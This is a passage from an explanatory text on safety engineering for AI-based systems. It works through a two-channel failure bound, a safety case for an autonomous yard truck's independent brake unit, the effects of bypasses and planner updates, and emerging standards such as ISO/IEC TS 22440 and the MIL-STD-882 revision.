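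Their pair consists of a complex channel and one simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. For the simple channel, they use the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that would make it fail on at least one demand. If p is the chance that the complex channel fails on a given occasion and q is the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, then

P(both fail) ≤ p × q

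Multiplying the planner's probability of failure by the probability that the braking program contains a fault is legitimate because whether the program contains a fault doesn't change from one occasion to the next. A difficult scene can make the planner fail, but it can't put a fault into the braking program. The product is an upper limit on the probability that both fail together, since even a faulty program would handle some of the planner's mistakes correctly.

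The planner drives at a person in 20 of the yard's 100,000 encounters a year, so p is 0.0002. If the engineers estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the braking program has a fault, the planner and the program fail together in at most 2 encounters per million, or 0.2 a year, regardless of how hard the scenes are.

The result depends on demanding assumptions, including that perfection is plausible, which it isn't for the brake unit as a whole. Most of the unit's PFD in the earlier breakdown came from the sensor and the brakes, so Littlewood and Rushby's argument could apply only to the logic, and engineers would have to add the sensor and brake failures separately. The argument suits a mechanical interlock or a pressure trip better, because the measurement is simple.

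Engineers also have to justify q. They can't measure it by testing a single program, because one program is either perfect or not. They have to estimate it from proofs, reviews and experience with similar programs, and two careful engineers may disagree by a factor of ten. A program that perfectly meets a wrong specification does not count as perfect, since it will still fail to stop for the kneeling mechanic.

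Finally, p and q are themselves uncertain, and one misunderstanding could make both worse than expected. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some shared mistake defeats both channels:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q

If C is only 1 in 100,000, the limit for the yard rises from 2 to 12 encounters per million. This limit is cautious, because the formula treats the shared mistake as defeating both channels every time. Halving q would barely change the total, so extra effort should go into rechecking the assumptions behind both designs, which might reduce C.

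This result does not help with a pair of neural networks, because nobody can credibly argue that a large trained network has no faults. Engineers have to measure how often both networks fail together.

### A safety case for the brake unit

A safety case brings all this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides the main conclusion into smaller claims and records the evidence for each claim and what would defeat it.

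For the yard truck, the main claim might be that the truck can drive forwards at up to 4 m/s, in the marked lanes, with at most 0.2 unhandled demands a year. This claim requires both a limit on the number of demands and a PFD of at most 0.01.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The unit detects anyone in the truck's path in time | 299 staged demands with no miss, in the yard's usual mix of weather, light and postures | A missed person, or a common condition that the tests left out |
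| The truck stops within the distance the unit assumes | Braking trials on wet ground with the heaviest trailer | A heavier trailer or worn tyres |
| The planner cannot block or delay a stop | The wiring diagram, and trials in which the planner commands full speed | Any movement command that works after the relay opens |
| Staff find hardware failures quickly | A test before each shift, with a target in front of the sensor | Missing records, or a failure that the test doesn't reveal |
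| The unit is on whenever the truck drives itself | A log on a separate device | Driving time with no permission signal from the unit |
| The planner creates at most 20 demands a year | An investigation of every trip and every near miss | More genuine trips after a change to the planner |

The claim about the unit being on is easy to neglect, because it concerns the staff rather than the equipment. While somebody has bypassed the unit, its PFD is 1. If b is the share of driving time with a bypass, the overall PFD is

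(1 − b) × 0.01 + b

Bypassing the unit for 1% of the time, about 88 hours a year or one shift a month, raises the probability of failure on demand (PFD) from 0.01 to about 0.02, which doubles the number of unhandled demands. If the truck can move only while the unit sends a permission signal, switching the unit off stops the truck, and staff would have to fit a wire across the relay to keep it moving. A log that compares motor current with the permission signal would reveal such a wire.

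An update to the planner calls for new evidence even if nobody has touched the brake unit. Runtime assurance lets developers change the primary controller without proving the switching rule again, but a PFD is an average over the demands that the planner happens to create. Suppose the unit misses 0.5% of demands by day and 25% at dusk:

| | Demands a year by day | Demands a year at dusk | PFD | Missed demands a year |
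|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 19.6 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| New planner | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.054 | 0.11 |

The developers have removed 90% of the planner's dangerous errors, but the number of missed demands has fallen by less than half because the remaining errors are the ones the brake unit handles worst. Multiplying the 2 remaining demands a year by the old PFD of 0.01 gives 0.02 missed demands a year, about a fifth of the true figure.

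After each planner update, the team could run the new version on recorded scenes and compare its dangerous errors with the old version's. If the new version's errors are of the same kinds and no more frequent, the existing tests of the brake unit still apply. New kinds of error require new staged demands. Changing the brake unit's own program resets its count of successes, so there is good reason to change it rarely.

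The authors should also decide in advance what happens if evidence contradicts a claim. If the unit misses a kneeling mechanic in a test, the claim about detection is false, and the truck should not drive itself where people kneel until the team has fixed the unit and repeated the tests. Without such a rule, the yard's managers would have to decide under pressure whether one miss matters.

### Standards in preparation

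ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification, TS 22440, that would turn some of this into requirements for AI. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing or checking safety functions. The yard truck's brake unit is an example of the second.

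Part 2 will offer guidance on the same subjects, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 will contain worked examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Engineers are meant to use the specification with existing functional-safety standards, so it would add to the SIL requirements without replacing them.

The revision of MIL-STD-882 has moved slowly since the Pentagon chartered a working group for it in September 2021. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing from the Defense Department's engineering office, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard and ranked them by priority. The working group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it in favour of a civilian one, or combining the two. A new edition, MIL-STD-882F, would follow only if the group recommended a revision and the Defense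 Standardization Council approved it.

In September 2025, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering still listed the update among the group's current work. The Air Force's September 2023 edition was still current in June 2026.

Military programmes with learned functions therefore still have to use the existing matrix and work out for themselves what "design" and "code" analysis should mean for a network. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, lets them adapt its table of level-of-rigour tasks if the buyer and the developer both approve. It also warns that a safety programme will probably fall short if the contract doesn't specify the tasks.

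This flexibility is useful because a fixed list from 2018 could not cover every kind of learned function. But the buyer and the developer usually both want the system delivered on time. If they agree to drop the code analysis of a network, they should have to show which evidence about the safety control entity replaces it, and somebody outside the programme should check that evidence.
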